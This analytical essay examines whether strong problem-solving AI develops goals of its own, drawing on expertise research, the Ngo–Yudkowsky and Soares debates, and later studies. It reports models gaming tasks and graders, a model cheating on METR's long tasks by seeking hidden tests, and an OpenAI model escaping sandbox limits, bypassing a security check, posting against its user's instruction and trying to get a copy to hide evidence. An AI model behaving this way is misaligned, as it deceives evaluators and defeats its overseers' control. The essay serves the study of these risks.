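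According to VanLehn, the usual explanation is that expertise lets people "substitute recognition for search". An expert identifies the type of problem and recalls a method that fits it. In one experiment that Schoenfeld describes, a person heard only the words "a river steamer" and correctly expected a question comparing travel times upstream and downstream. *Expertise in Problem Solving* adds that novices respond to a problem's surface features and experts to its deeper structure. A novice might group problems that mention a ramp, while an expert might group problems that can be solved using conservation of energy.

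However, these problems were easy for the experts, so the studies can't show how experts handle problems that are hard for them. The direction of reasoning also isn't a reliable sign of expertise. Trafton and Reiser report earlier studies in which beginners learning the programming language LISP tended to work forwards from the input towards the goal.

Chess research provides better evidence of what experts recognise. Adriaan de Groot briefly showed players a position from the middle of a game and asked them to rebuild it from memory. According to Schoenfeld, masters were almost perfect and novices did badly, but masters had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. When a position was almost a standard one, masters often rebuilt the standard one because they expected to see it. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained such results with "chunks", groups of pieces that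 a player remembers as a single unit. Researchers estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

Remembering a position is different from choosing a move. Schoenfeld points out that chess players at the limit of their ability still do a lot of strategic thinking, and that mathematicians do the same on non-routine problems. People have a special reason to rely on recognition, because they can hold only about seven chunks in mind at once. A reasoning model can look back at tens of thousands of tokens of its own working, so it might reasonably use a different mix of search and recognition.

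### One problem solved twice

Another of Schoenfeld's examples asks for a short formula for the sum

1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + *n*/(*n* + 1)!

where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on.

A solver with no method in mind could begin with the subgoal of finding a pattern. The first term is 1/2, the first two add up to 5/6, and the first three add up to 23/24. These totals fall short of 1 by 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24, and the denominators are 2!, 3! and 4!. This suggests the formula 1 − 1/(*n* + 1)! for the sum of the first *n* terms.

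The solver now has to prove the formula, which leads to a smaller goal of showing that if it holds for *n* terms, adding the next term, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)!, gives 1 − 1/(*n* + 2)!. The fractions have different denominators, so the solver rewrites 1/(*n* + 1)! as (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 2)!. The numerators −(*n* + 2) and *n* + 1 add up to −1, which leaves −1/(*n* + 2)!, as required. Since the formula also holds for one term, it holds for any number of terms.

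Someone who has seen many such sums may recognise one that "telescopes", meaning that neighbouring terms cancel. The fraction *k*/(*k* + 1)! equals 1/*k*! − 1/(*k* + 1)!, so the sum is

(1 − 1/2!) + (1/2! − 1/3!) + … + (1/*n*! − 1/(*n* + 1)!)

Everything cancels except the first 1 and the last fraction, which gives the formula in one line.

The two methods overlap. The solver who set subgoals also had to recognise 2, 6 and 24 as factorials. The solver who tried telescoping would have had to search for another approach if the terms hadn't cancelled. On a harder problem, a mathematician might use recognition to choose an approach, then use search to find out whether it works. AlphaProof similarly combines a network's suggestions with a tree search.

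### Sudden insight

Some mathematicians describe solutions that seem to arrive without any search. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that he had been working on a new class of functions before he left on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly realised that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain immediately and checked the result when he got home. Jacques Hadamard collected similar accounts in a 1945 book and described a pattern of hard conscious work, rest, a sudden idea and careful checking.

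Poincaré suspected that his unconscious mind tried many combinations of ideas and that only those that appealed to his sense of beauty reached his awareness. If he was right, insight is a search in which the mathematician never notices the rejected options. But he was recalling events from more than 25 years earlier, and he could not observe the process he proposed. People are also more likely to tell such stories about ideas that succeeded, though Poincaré admitted that the feeling of certainty was sometimes wrong. Hambrick (1998) summarises another 1980 paper by Larkin and colleagues, which warns that calling a skill "intuition" may name it without explaining it.

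Psychologists have suggested a different explanation, that insight changes which possibilities a person searches. In a classic experiment, people had to attach a candle to a wall using various objects, including a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, but people first have to stop seeing it as just a container. VanLehn gives a more ordinary example of misreading a problem. A 60-year-old man immediately said that the men in the river puzzle needed two trips, because they weighed 400 pounds in total and the boat held 200. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he suggested a system of ropes. He began to solve the intended puzzle only after the experimenter told him that someone had to row the boat. On this view, skilled search isn't enough, because a solver can search efficiently through the wrong set of possibilities.

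### Handaxes and theorems

Yudkowsky's claim that people prove theorems with machinery evolved for other purposes rests on an account of human evolution that he gave in his talks with Ngo. He suggests that early gains in intelligence may have come from something like sexual selection for neatly chipped flint handaxes. Later, in his account, people gained more by outwitting each other, which required them to model other minds. Applying the same ability to themselves made their thinking much more general. Our ancestors didn't have more children by building nuclear power plants, but the genes that helped them make handaxes and outwit each other also made power plants possible. Beavers, by contrast, build dams with specialised abilities that they can't use to design anything else.

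This has some support in psychology. Schoenfeld describes a study in which people planned a day of errands, and their planning resembled what researchers had seen in mathematics. They set priorities, noticed opportunities and revised the whole plan when a detail made it unworkable. Checking one's progress also works much the same way in reading, writing and mathematics.

The studies of heuristics and chess show how narrow a trained skill can be. Chess masters remembered real positions better than weaker players did, but they had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. So although the same brain can learn to prove theorems and to manipulate people, getting better at theorems doesn't necessarily make someone better at manipulation. Yudkowsky's claim requires a more general kind of learning. He wrote that handaxes and taking over the world are connected "by default" if you learn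 to chip handaxes in a very general way.

### The genomic bottleneck

Ngo replied that human generality came from pressures that neural networks don't face, including the limit on how much parents can pass on through their genes, which he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. But developers can copy a trained network's weights exactly, so a new copy starts with everything the old one learned.

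Under the transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky, a commenter argued that genome size can't be what limits how much knowledge genes pass on, because most of the genome is junk. Another replied that useful DNA is harder to maintain than junk, since natural selection has to keep removing harmful mutations from it. Ngo answered that he meant several obstacles combined, including the difficulty of getting knowledge out of parents' brains and into children's. He said his claim would be false if passing on more knowledge through genes weren't very useful. Newborn deer can walk almost immediately, so evolution can provide some skills in advance, but Ngo thought walking at birth had taken a very long time to evolve.

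He also thought that people want power because their ancestors lived in tribes that rewarded it, and that evolved emotions drive people to pursue goals. Without those emotions, he told Yudkowsky, people would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Since evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, he expected an Einstein-level scientist to be much easier to build than an Einstein-level conqueror. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what scientific ability and the ability to conquer have in common will overestimate how far they can separate them.

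Ngo's argument is strongest against the inference from human history to machines. It doesn't rule out general skills in networks, because other pressures, such as pretraining on text about nearly everything, might produce them.

### Von Neumann as an example

Yudkowsky also told Ngo that human quirks seem to matter less as people approach Einstein's level, and gave John von Neumann as his example. Von Neumann made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing, and helped develop the theory of utility functions, which score outcomes so that someone with consistent preferences always chooses the option with the highest expected score. Yudkowsky's point was that von Neumann was more than a narrow specialist, and also formed opinions about politics and wondered whether he had a utility function. Yudkowsky thought that doing difficult enough things forces the different parts of a mind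 to work together, and that explicit reflection of this kind is a possible later stage.

One commenter, who had read about von Neumann's life, found his behavior far from consistent. Von Neumann was terrified of dying at the end of his life, but he had overeaten for years and supposedly wrecked a car about once a year. Another reader answered that overeating might be reasonable for someone who cared mostly about doing science while his brain still worked well, but found the driving harder to defend. A different reply under the same transcript was that the argument only requires that, when people succeed in steering events, the consequentialist-like parts of their thinking are responsible, not that people are perfect consequentialists.

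I think that reply answers the point about the cars, but it doesn't make von Neumann much better evidence. He lived through a revolution in Hungary, emigrated to the United States and worked on the atomic bomb, any of which could give someone political opinions. Grigori Perelman, another great mathematician, was the first to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and he turned down both the million dollars and a Fields Medal. He surely thought about his goals too, but he didn't use his talent to gain influence.

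Another comment under the transcript warns against using people as counterexamples. When a human does powerful work without the expected danger, the commenter says, you have to look at that particular "human engine" and its circumstances to see why. That is fair, but human peculiarities can also explain why some brilliant people are ambitious, so the same caution applies to examples on the other side.

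### Search, recognition and motive

People who solve hard problems mix search with recognition, and they seem to search more as problems become less familiar. The best evidence is Schoenfeld's mathematician, who had few of the relevant facts ready and succeeded by exploring ideas and dropping them. This supports the first half of the 2021–2022 claim for human solvers, though nobody knows what happens before a sudden insight. It also means that a system can recognise most of its moves and still count as searching.

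Evidence from human mathematicians can't show whether a skilled searcher must also have a motive of its own, because every human mathematician has motives. People want food, company and approval long before they learn algebra. Mathematicians also need some reason to spend years on a problem, such as curiosity, ambition or a salary, so motive and persistence nearly always appear together in people. In contrast, a program can make a model keep working for 88 hours without giving it any reason to care about the answer. To separate skill from motive, researchers would need solvers of similar ability whose drives differed greatly or were missing, and people don't vary enough for that.

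## The argument from skill at search to goals of the system's own

Human mathematicians can't show whether skill at search brings goals with it, so the second half of the 2021–2022 claim rests mostly on argument. Its proponents never set it out as a numbered list, but it has roughly four steps:

1. Solving hard new problems requires strong search.
2. Strong search finds ways around obstacles.
3. The ability to search in this way is not confined to the domain where the system learned it.
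4. So a system with this ability will pursue outcomes nobody chose, or is one small change away from pursuing them.

Yudkowsky would add "by default" to every line. The last line also combines two different conclusions, that the system already pursues outcomes nobody chose and that it is one small change away from doing so. A system of the first kind is already dangerous, while the second kind becomes dangerous only if somebody makes the change or training makes it by accident. The first three steps include no account of where a goal would come from, so they support the second conclusion much better than the first.

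### Which obstacles a search can get around

A system that is good at search can also find ways around obstacles, almost by definition. For example, one puzzle is to get from 1 to 11 by doubling or adding 3. If someone forbids the number 4, a player who has only memorised the short route (1, 4, 8, 11) is stuck, but a search program finds 1, 2, 5, 8, 11 instead. The program can do this without any desire to reach 11, as long as it has a rule that scores 11 above every other number.

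But the program can only get around obstacles that are part of its model. If you reach for the plug, it does nothing, because no move in the puzzle involves the plug. A reader made this point about chess in the online discussion of Soares's 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A chess program makes excellent long plans, but it won't stop you from flipping the board over or refusing to move its pieces. The reader concluded that either chess programs count as wanting things, in which case we can't infer anything about a system's conduct in the real world from its "wanting", or a system can make long plans without wanting anything.

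This is a fair objection to the word "wanting", but it weakens the argument less, because the argument is about systems whose model of the world includes people and power supplies. In his 2021 notes on the talks between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares compared a powerful plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. To hit the target reliably, the plan has to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when mirrors are in the way. In this analogy, shutting the AI down scatters the beam, and trying to change its goal puts up mirrors. Developers therefore want a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except their own.

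Yudkowsky liked the analogy and thought it explained why corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, conflicts with being good at making powerful plans. He also described workshops where participants spent several days trying to specify a system that lets you shut it down without steering you into doing so, and every proposal failed. Those failures are evidence that corrigibility is hard to specify for an ideal planner, but they are much weaker evidence about what a trained network will do, because nobody writes a specification for one.

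Yudkowsky argued in advance that one kind of counterexample would be no evidence about powerful planners. This is a system that doesn't avoid being switched off, but that learns only from situations it has already been in and can't imagine new ones. He seems right, since such a system can't foresee being switched off. His objection applies less to a reasoning model, which can describe what would happen if someone switched it off.

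### Whether the skill leaves its domain

The third step, like Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars, is about what a system could do if something directed it to a new task, even if it never needs to. Yudkowsky separated two questions about science in the same way. He asked whether an AI has to model itself as part of the world to do science, and whether developers will build an AI so close to modelling itself that it starts doing so by accident, especially if that helps a little with the task. Ngo strongly doubted that an AI would acquire a model of itself by accident. He thought nearly every organism has one because evolution selected strongly for it.

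The best example against the third step, already available in 2021, was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. Without anything like general intelligence, it had solved a problem that Yudkowsky once expected superintelligences to solve on their way to nanotechnology. He admitted that he could not have predicted this for 2021. He told Ngo that if designing nanomachines took the same kind of thinking as protein folding, people might be able to do it safely with AlphaFold's successor. He didn't believe it took the same kind of thinking, but his list of the more plausible miracles included a similar system, one that designs nanomachines by combining huge numbers of shallow patterns and never learns generally enough to notice the people around it.

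In a related prediction in his notes, Soares expected that AI built on shallow patterns would neither save the world nor destroy it, and that a change in kind would come once systems could make plans deep enough to be frightening. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him and that he might keep being surprised. On this view, if the change has not yet happened, years of harmless success by language models are no evidence against the argument. The view is therefore hard to refute unless its supporters say which achievements would mean that the change had happened.

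### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo's hypothetical planner is the clearest attempt to describe a system that is skilled at search but has no goals of its own. You give it a goal and a situation other than your own, and it writes a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. In his later summary, Ngo contrasted this planner with an AI that chooses what to say in order to achieve its own goals. He argued that both have to reason about consequences, but only the second is a consequentialist.

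Suppose you ask the planner how a builder in an imaginary country could win a contract to build a bridge. The plan might involve bribing an official, which harms no one because the country and the official don't exist. If you then describe a real country and name a real official, the planner writes the same sort of plan, but this one would work. The planner itself hasn't changed or acquired a new drive. Yudkowsky wanted people to meditate on this until they saw that the danger had always been in "the structure of planning", not in whether the system cared about reality.

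Soares then objected, on behalf of future readers, that writing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the difference was so small ("one line of outer shell command") that the planner would be dangerous in many of the same ways.

He conceded more than that remark suggests, calling the planner a coherent thing to try to build and saying it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He still worried about it for two reasons. Training a system on imaginary situations might produce one that cares about more than imaginary situations, much as natural selection rewarded having descendants without producing creatures that explicitly aim to have them. And a plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to its real readers.

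The exchange gives Yudkowsky good support for the "one small change" half of the conclusion but little for the other half, because in the bridge example a person supplied both the target and the real country. If the official takes a real bribe, somebody chose that outcome. The argument that the system would have goals of its own depends on his first worry, a claim about training that neither man could test in 2021. Still, the missing command is a weak safeguard in practice, because companies have an obvious commercial reason to add it.

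Ngo then tried to make the planner safer. He divided each plan into a part that cooperates with whoever carries it out and a part that works against them, and wondered whether training could make the second part very small. A developer might also let the planner output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and keeping only the good parts. He said he could easily build a system that gives safe high-level advice, and wrote a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Good advice can take a lot of thinking to find even when it is short, and he thought the danger was in that thinking.

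Ngo asked whether developers could at least get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs nanomachines, because it would be enough to work out that some action would kill the operators. Recent figures show how large 1% can be, though not whether a model would use it to manipulate people. OpenAI's model wrote about 130 billion tokens in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and 1% of that is 1.3 billion tokens, or thousands of books.

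### The same test for a theorem prover

AlphaProof accepts only statements in Lean, so giving it the real world in place of an imaginary one does nothing dangerous. In principle, you could write a theorem that some sequence of actions leads to a certain outcome, and a proof that constructs the sequence would contain a plan. But you would first have to model the world in Lean, which is nearly the whole difficulty of planning, so turning a formal prover into an agent would take much more than changing one line.

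Yudkowsky accepted something close to this. In the 2021 conversation, he told Ngo that mathematics that doesn't describe anything on Earth lacks an important part of what makes a problem dangerous. He said an AI that studies data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", since it never has to design an experiment. But he warned that training might still produce an active scientist if that happened to be a simple way to do the job.

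A reasoning model that writes proofs in prose is much closer to Ngo's planner than a formal prover is. It has already learned about people, companies and computers from its training text, so the user can ask for a plan instead of a proof without first building a model of the world. How close a prover is to being an agent therefore depends much more on what else it knows than on how hard its theorems are. A prose model that can only manage school geometry may be closer to an agent than a formal prover that can settle the ABC conjecture, though far less capable.

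### Long tasks and wanting

In his 2023 essay, Soares replied to people who asked when those who had expected "agents" would admit that language models don't seem to want much. He answered that AI systems were bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything, and that these were more or less the same fact. Plans in the real world keep running into obstacles, he argued, so a system that succeeds anyway has to keep overcoming them and returning to the same target. If it switched to a new target after each setback, it would rarely reach the original one.

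The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi supports this, because small errors ruin a long answer. If each of a project's 50 stages has a 10% chance of going wrong, a system that can't recover finishes 0.5% of the time, while one that recovers from 95% of the problems finishes 78% of the time.

Soares said it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to become good at such tasks without coming to want things more, in his behavioural sense. He also claimed, while admitting he had given even less argument for it, that the system's target need not be the one developers trained it on or asked it for. If both claims are right, a person who tries to switch the system off is one more obstacle to its target.

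One objection is that the system could write the whole plan beforehand and then stay switched off. A reader proposed an oracle, a system that only answers questions, which could design a fusion power plant and explain how to get the materials and manage the project. An oracle can't change the world during training to make its answers come true, so the reader saw no reason for training to give it wants. Another reader answered that an oracle this good would have to foresee obstacles at least as well as an agent does, since it can't watch what happens and adapt. The second reader also doubted that wanting in the behaviour sense was the right thing to worry about, because whether an AI wants in that sense depends on how people connect it to the world rather than on how it thinks.

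Soares had earlier argued that such plans can't be complete, and a participant quoted his argument in the discussion. A biologist chooses each experiment based on the previous result. If every experiment has two possible results, a plan for 30 of them needs over a billion branches, and each branch has to contain whatever the biologist would have learned along the way. The only workable plan is to keep a reasoner running and tell it what happens. Soares thought people would then have to make the reasoner itself safe.

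### A want that the user can change

Paul Christiano was not convinced, and argued in the discussion that a system may be very good at saying which action would maximise X without wanting X. You can test this by asking the same system about Y. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at predicting the results of actions, and the user supplies the target. Such a system can also deal with obstacles, because the user can describe each new one and ask again.

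Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between two meanings of "want". If wanting X only means finding good ways to get X when asked, people can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what a system wants or test for it. A system that wants X only in this sense won't necessarily undermine anyone's tests.

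Another participant described how developers might train such a system for a six-month project. A person reviews one hour of its work at a time and rates how promising the actions look. The system is never rewarded for the final result, so it may learn to do what reviewers find promising without aiming for any particular result six months away. The participant conceded that a system trained this way might perform much worse. The method also wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who pointed out in 2021 that winning approval is an outcome too. But that outcome is only an hour away, and a system that plans no further ahead has much less reason to acquire power or resist being switched off.

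Christiano also thought that AI systems could have dangerous wants. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that has reliably accompanied it. He attributed this to the breadth of the system's training and its competence, and saw no special connection with long tasks. His view is more worrying for reasoning models than Soares's, because developers reward these models on a very large number of short problems. On Christiano's view, wanting is also something to look for in every new model, whereas Soares's view allows people to wait for models that can run large engineering projects.

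One defender of Soares replied that wants set by a prompt are still wants. In this participant's view, wanting comes in degrees, and language models already do it to some extent when a user gives them a goal and a program repeatedly calls on them to take the next step. Soares had claimed that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting must be hidden or beyond control. This is a good defence of the essay's title, but it makes the case for danger depend entirely on the claim that the systems will pursue something other than what people asked for, which is the claim Soares argued for least.

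One critic predicted that AI systems would handle long tasks, such as writing a book with foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", which is consequentialism in the motive sense. The critic put a 70% chance on AI novels winning at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookshop by December 2025. If that happened, the critic was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. An opponent objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody yet knew how to measure it. The critic suggested polling AI researchers on how much a given system seems to want things.

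Novels would be a poor test because, as Christiano pointed out, an author can decide what will happen and then go back to plant the hints, and nothing in the world interferes with the manuscript. But Soares's own example of a long task was a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing, so if models write one without any sign of wanting, he can't simply say he meant a different sort of task.

Several participants were, in effect, arguing about whether a temporary goal needs a permanent one behind it. One wrote that optimisation can be a useful subroutine without being the "top-level loop". A person can pursue almost any goal for a while without devoting a lifetime to it, and an assistant can do what you ask without a master plan. Another compared some human wants to an apple pie business that forms when pies are profitable and dissolves without resisting when they aren't. Someone answered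 that the owners probably wanted money or status, and that those wants do last. A defender of Soares argued similarly that someone who answers a question about how to destroy the world doesn't want to destroy it but does have some goal that answering serves. Both replies rely on examples of people, who always have lasting wants, so neither can settle whether an AI's temporary goals need lasting ones.

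### Three ways out

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepted the link between long tasks and wanting when he later reviewed the essay. He noted that an investor may complain that language models don't work stubbornly towards distant goals, while someone worried about safety is relieved by the same fact. Companies are trying to solve the investor's problem, and the more they succeed, the worse they make the safety problem. But he thought the essay didn't prove that disaster would follow, and he gave three ways it might not.

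An AI could want to finish a long project but, like many people, have a stronger desire to act with integrity that wins whenever the two conflict. Or developers could shape the AI's desire to finish the project so that it doesn't make betrayal attractive in new situations. Byrnes thought one way of doing this, supervising the process instead of the result, was sound in principle, but he doubted it was practical. Or people could choose not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep humans in the loop despite the economic pressure.

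The first of these matters most for the numbered argument, because it means the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three steps are true. A system can be very good at getting around obstacles and still refuse to treat some things as obstacles. The question is whether training can reliably produce such a refusal and whether it lasts as the system becomes more capable.

### The argument from novel science

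In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett start from tasks that people will want AI to do, and they define "hard", which the 2021 talks had not done. A hard task has an enormous number of possible action sequences, very few of which succeed. People can describe the result they want but not the steps to reach it. The obstacles are unlike those the AI trained on, and overcoming them takes many different skills. Their main examples are curing cancer and the Manhattan Project, which designed and built the atomic bomb in three years.

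Like Yudkowsky's book of regulations, an AI could not hold a ready response to every obstacle in such a task, so it has to work out new strategies as it goes. Good strategies have nothing in common except that they lead to the result, so the AI must be able to recognise which actions do that. Gillen and Barnett conclude that its behaviour will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that the AI can be described well as taking actions to achieve an outcome.

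They also define a consequentialist goal. If *A* stands for the actions, *F* for the future state they lead to, and *S* for success, the goal is consequentialist when

P(*S* | *F*, *A*) = P(*S* | *F*)

The equation means that once you know the outcome, you don't need to know what the AI did to judge whether it succeeded. This holds if success means only that a patient is free of cancer and otherwise unharmed. But it fails if success also requires that nobody lie to the patient during treatment, because two treatments can end in the same state even though only one involved a lie. Gillen and Barnett point out that people have many constraints of this kind, including disgust, fear of heights and the rule against killing.

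Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is also among their examples of work on this scale, and it shows that we can infer little about danger from the definition. The equation holds for a proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was written. So a system that aims only to produce valid proofs has a consequentialist goal, but the state it aims for is a piece of text. The argument implies danger only if that state is a state of the world, as it is with cancer.

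Gillen and Barnett add the premise about goals that the first three steps leave out. They expect a capable AI to end up with an unintended goal, because developers can reward only behaviour and many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. Like Yudkowsky, they say this is likely with current methods but not inevitable. The whole argument depends on how strong the evidence for this premise is.

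### The steps that mathematics can test

Mathematics is a good test of the first step because the problems can be as hard and as new as the tester wants, and a computer can check the answers. It only partly tests the second step, because a prover runs into dead ends but nobody obstructs it.

The third step needs a comparison that competition results don't provide. Researchers could train a copy of a language model with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then test whether it plans better than the original in unrelated domains, such as running a simulated business. A large gain would support Yudkowsky's view that the skills develop together, while improvement only at mathematics would support Ngo's view.

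Mathematics provides almost no evidence about whether a system skilled at search has goals of its own, because someone else picks every theorem. A partial exception is the solver that Dang and colleagues found exploiting a loophole in its grader's instructions. It was getting full marks for wrong proofs, an outcome nobody had chosen. That outcome lasted no longer than the problem, and a better grader would have removed it. But it arose in the way Gillen and Barnett describe, because passing the grader and proving the theorem had looked the same to the people who set up the reward.

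## How strong problem-solvers behave when they can act

A theorem prover that can only write text has few opportunities to misbehave. AlphaProof can only write proof steps in Lean, and OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model worked without tools or internet access. Neither could have broken into a computer or posted its results where someone had told it not to, so their good conduct doesn't show what a skilled problem-solver does when it can act. To learn that, we need to study models that can run commands and sometimes have a dishonest way to reach their target.

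There is now plenty of evidence about consequentialist behaviour in models, but much less about consequentialist motives, where a model has a standing goal of its own.

### Before and after reasoning training

The most useful experiments compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs of publicly available models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1. It reports how often each model gamed its task, meaning that it did something its developers and users did not intend but that scored well.

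Researchers built eight settings in which a model could cheat. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, so it can only reach the quota by logging an invalid sale. In another, a file that should describe a task is empty, and the marking program checks only that the answer is in the right format. The model cheats if it invents an answer without mentioning the empty file. In each of two programming settings, one test passes only if the code produces a wrong output.

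In all four pairs, the model cheated more often after reinforcement learning. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, so a cheating rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair where the earlier model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Among the other three pairs, the smallest increase was 56%, for DeepSeek.

The rate roughly quadrupled on average in settings that involved coding and rose by 43% in the others. The training of all four models included mathematics and programming problems, so practice on similar tasks probably explains part of the difference. But some of the earlier models could hardly make progress in the more complicated settings, so they could not cheat there. Part of the increase therefore reflects greater ability rather than a greater inclination to cheat.

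The researchers also varied how long models could reason. All six models in this test cheated more at high effort than at low effort, as expected if more test-time compute means a deeper search that finds more loopholes. But for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with reasoning switched off. Extra reasoning can evidently lead a model to reconsider a shortcut as well as to find one.

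The wording of the prompt often made more difference. When the researchers told models not to use the particular trick available, cheating almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell less in the programming ones. When they told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented answers to the empty file fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, where it was 7%. Christiano had argued that people can change what a system wants by changing the prompt, and these results partly support this. However, ordinary users usually won't know which trick to forbid, as the researchers did.

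One experiment comes closer to testing a motive. The model sorts a user's email, and a colleague writes to recommend replacing the model with a better email assistant. The experiment measured whether the model hid this message more often than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. Doing so would look like self-preservation, but a model aiming only for a good rating would also have a reason to hide the message, and the experiment can't distinguish these motives.

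### When the reward itself is wrong

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the cheating came from tricks that earlier training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Researchers can test the effect of a bad reward more directly by deliberately using one in training.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models with graders that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow subject. As training continued, the models behaved worse in general, especially those without safety training. The reward is only a number and contains very little information about how to behave, so the researchers suspect that training drew on a representation of bad behaviour that the model already had.

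These models were learning to give wrong answers, so their broader misconduct is unlikely to have come from getting better at hard problems. A faulty reward can apparently cause misconduct without any improvement in search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking in production training as further evidence that rewarding some kinds of cheating can lead to worse conduct, such as sabotage.

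*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) bears more directly on the motive sense of consequentialist thinking. It defines a reward-seeking model as one that chooses to please its grader even when it knows its developers would not want this. Reward-seeking tended to rise during a production training run, and models trained to cheat showed substantially more of it than unmodified versions.

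A model could carry the goal of pleasing the grader from one task to the next, as Christiano expected of systems that get high reward in many settings. This goal is still narrower than the ones Yudkowsky feared, because a model whose only goal is to please its current grader has no fixed plan for the world outside the task. The cause of the upward trend is also unclear, because over a production run a model becomes more skilled, meets more kinds of task and finds more flaws in its rewards at the same time.

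### Cheating on METR's long tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, summarises a model's skill as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable time horizon because the model cheated so much. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

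METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden tests and the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

The success rate depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if METR excludes the cheating attempts. The table gives the actual results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

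| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at them.

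In Soares's behavioural sense, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to want to pass the test much more than it wants to do the task as set. The comparison is a little unfair, because an honest solution also passes the test, so counting cheating as success can't lower the estimate. The model might also have solved some of these tasks honestly if no trick had been available. But the gap between the two estimates is so large that any description of the model's target has to take it into account.

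METR also warned that its prompts and the wording of its tasks may affect the cheating rate, so the figures do not measure a fixed trait. METR focused on the model's abilities and did not test its goals in depth. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misconduct.

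METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. This makes the motive sense even harder to test, since apparent good conduct could result from good motives or better concealment.

### The model that solved the unit distance problem

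The OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem in May 2026 offers a rare chance to see how a system that has produced a research result in mathematics behaves when it can act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, then paused access because of what the model did.

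According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment where a model runs its commands. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one case, OpenAI had a model compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its user had told it to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that prevented this. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

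This is a clear case of consequentialism in the behaviour sense, but the goal came from a document the model had read. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model wanted publicity. It had two conflicting instructions and worked to carry out the wrong one.

In another case, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them, and when a security check blocked it, it found a way around the check. It treated the check as an obstacle, as the argument from skill at search predicts, but it told the user what it was doing.

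OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. After training to improve this, the model followed its instructions for longer. Some of the misconduct may therefore have come from forgetting a restriction more than from determination. Forgetting can't explain the case of the private solutions, where the model's output identified what it was getting around.

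After adding new monitoring, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks. This is the company's account of its own model and covers only a short period.

The same model did the mathematics and misbehaved, but that doesn't show that its mathematical ability caused the misconduct. OpenAI had also built it to persist for days and to act without supervision, and either trait could produce this behaviour in a model that is weak at geometry.

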